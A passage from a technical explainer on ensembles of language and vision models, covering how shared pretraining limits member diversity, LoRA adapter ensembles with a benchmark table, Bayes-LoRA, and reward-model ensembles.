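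The last row goes beyond the measured range and is probably too optimistic, because the formula leaves 14% of the spread even when the members share all their training and would be identical. The formula is also based on one shared starting model per size, none with more than about 170 million parameters. The largest model kept 38% of its spread after the latest branch, while one of the smaller models kept only 25%, so much larger models might lose less than the formula predicts.

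The same problem affects SWAG, whose samples share nearly all their training.

Rewarding branches for disagreeing did not help much. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added this reward to the training loss, the spread rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its previous value. But the individual members became worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the extra spread. Independent models still had more spread and a lower ensemble loss.

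### Ensembles of adapters

Most people who adapt a large language model never train its original weights at all. They use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves each weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + B · A

If W₀ is 1,000 × 1,000 and the rank is 8, then B is 1,000 × 8 and A is 8 × 1,000, so the adapter stores 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The members of an ensemble can therefore share W₀ and each have their own A and B. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) proposed this in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* because even one large language model can be hard to fit in memory. They report consistent improvements in accuracy and uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) applies the idea to Mistral-7B and uses the ensemble's uncertainty to compare how difficult several sets of multiple-choice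 questions are for the model.

Adapters limit how far ensemble members can move apart. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze their character-level models at 62.5% of training and trained two adapters for the rest. The spread between the adapted models was 9% to 18% of the spread between independent models, compared with 25% to 38% when all the weights could change. The pair of adapters also had a higher loss than one model that continued its ordinary training. However, the adapters had to replace more than a third of pretraining, which is harder than their usual use of fitting a pretrained model to one task.

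Adapter ensembles can do very well on such tasks. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) compared them with ensembles that retrain all the weights of every member. The table gives accuracy and NLL on photographs (CIFAR-100), skin lesions, wildlife species, recorded sounds and film reviews.

| Task | M | One model, all weights | One adapter | Ensemble, all weights | Ensemble of adapters |
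|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 16 | 76.6%, 1.181 | 79.6%, 0.671 | 79.8%, 0.745 | 82.5%, 0.587 |
| Skin lesions | 16 | 84.1%, 1.138 | 83.2%, 0.569 | 85.8%, 0.536 | 88.0%, 0.342 |
| Species | 4 | 42.6%, 1.054 | 47.7%, 0.662 | 49.6%, 0.716 | 49.3%, 0.610 |
| Sounds | 8 | 89.6%, 0.410 | 88.0%, 0.461 | 91.3%, 0.322 | 91.1%, 0.328 |
| Film reviews | 8 | 92.5%, 0.345 | 91.6%, 0.292 | 93.2%, 0.234 | 92.7%, 0.208 |

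On CIFAR-100 and the species task, one adapter already had a better NLL than the full ensemble. Much of this advantage comes from adapters being less overconfident, and these scores do not include temperature scaling, which would help the overconfident models most. But calibration cannot explain why the adapter ensembles were more accurate on CIFAR-100 and skin lesions. The number of trainable weights cannot explain it either. A single large adapter with almost as many trainable weights as all sixteen small ones reached only 77.0% on CIFAR-100.

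Mühlematter and colleagues found that adapters disagreed more than fully retrained models did, which seems to contradict Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, but the two studies use different baselines. In *LoRA-Ensemble*, the fully retrained models all start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it, while random starting values make the adapters diverge. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compare adapters with models that shared no training. Adapters may therefore be the best way to vary one pretrained model but still give much less variety than several pretraining runs.

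The savings are mainly in memory. Sixteen adapters and their shared model have 1.12 times as many parameters as one model, while a full ensemble has 16 times as many. On single images, the adapter ensemble also ran more than five times as fast as sixteen separate models, but it took about as long to train because every member still has to process the data.

Bayesian methods need only one adapter. Bayes-LoRA, for example, fits a Laplace approximation to the adapter's weights after training. On the film reviews, it lowered the NLL of one adapter from 0.292 to 0.247. If the loss of the adapter ensemble falls as 1/M towards its asymptote, an ensemble of two adapters would have about the same loss. Bayes-LoRA was less accurate than an ordinary single adapter, and its predictions took more than ten times as long as those of the eight-adapter ensemble.

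Shared pretraining also limits ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Developers usually make a reward model by fine-tuning a pretrained language model, so reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed share most of their training. An ensemble can give a lower score to answers on which its members disagree, but it can't correct for an answer that all of them overrate.
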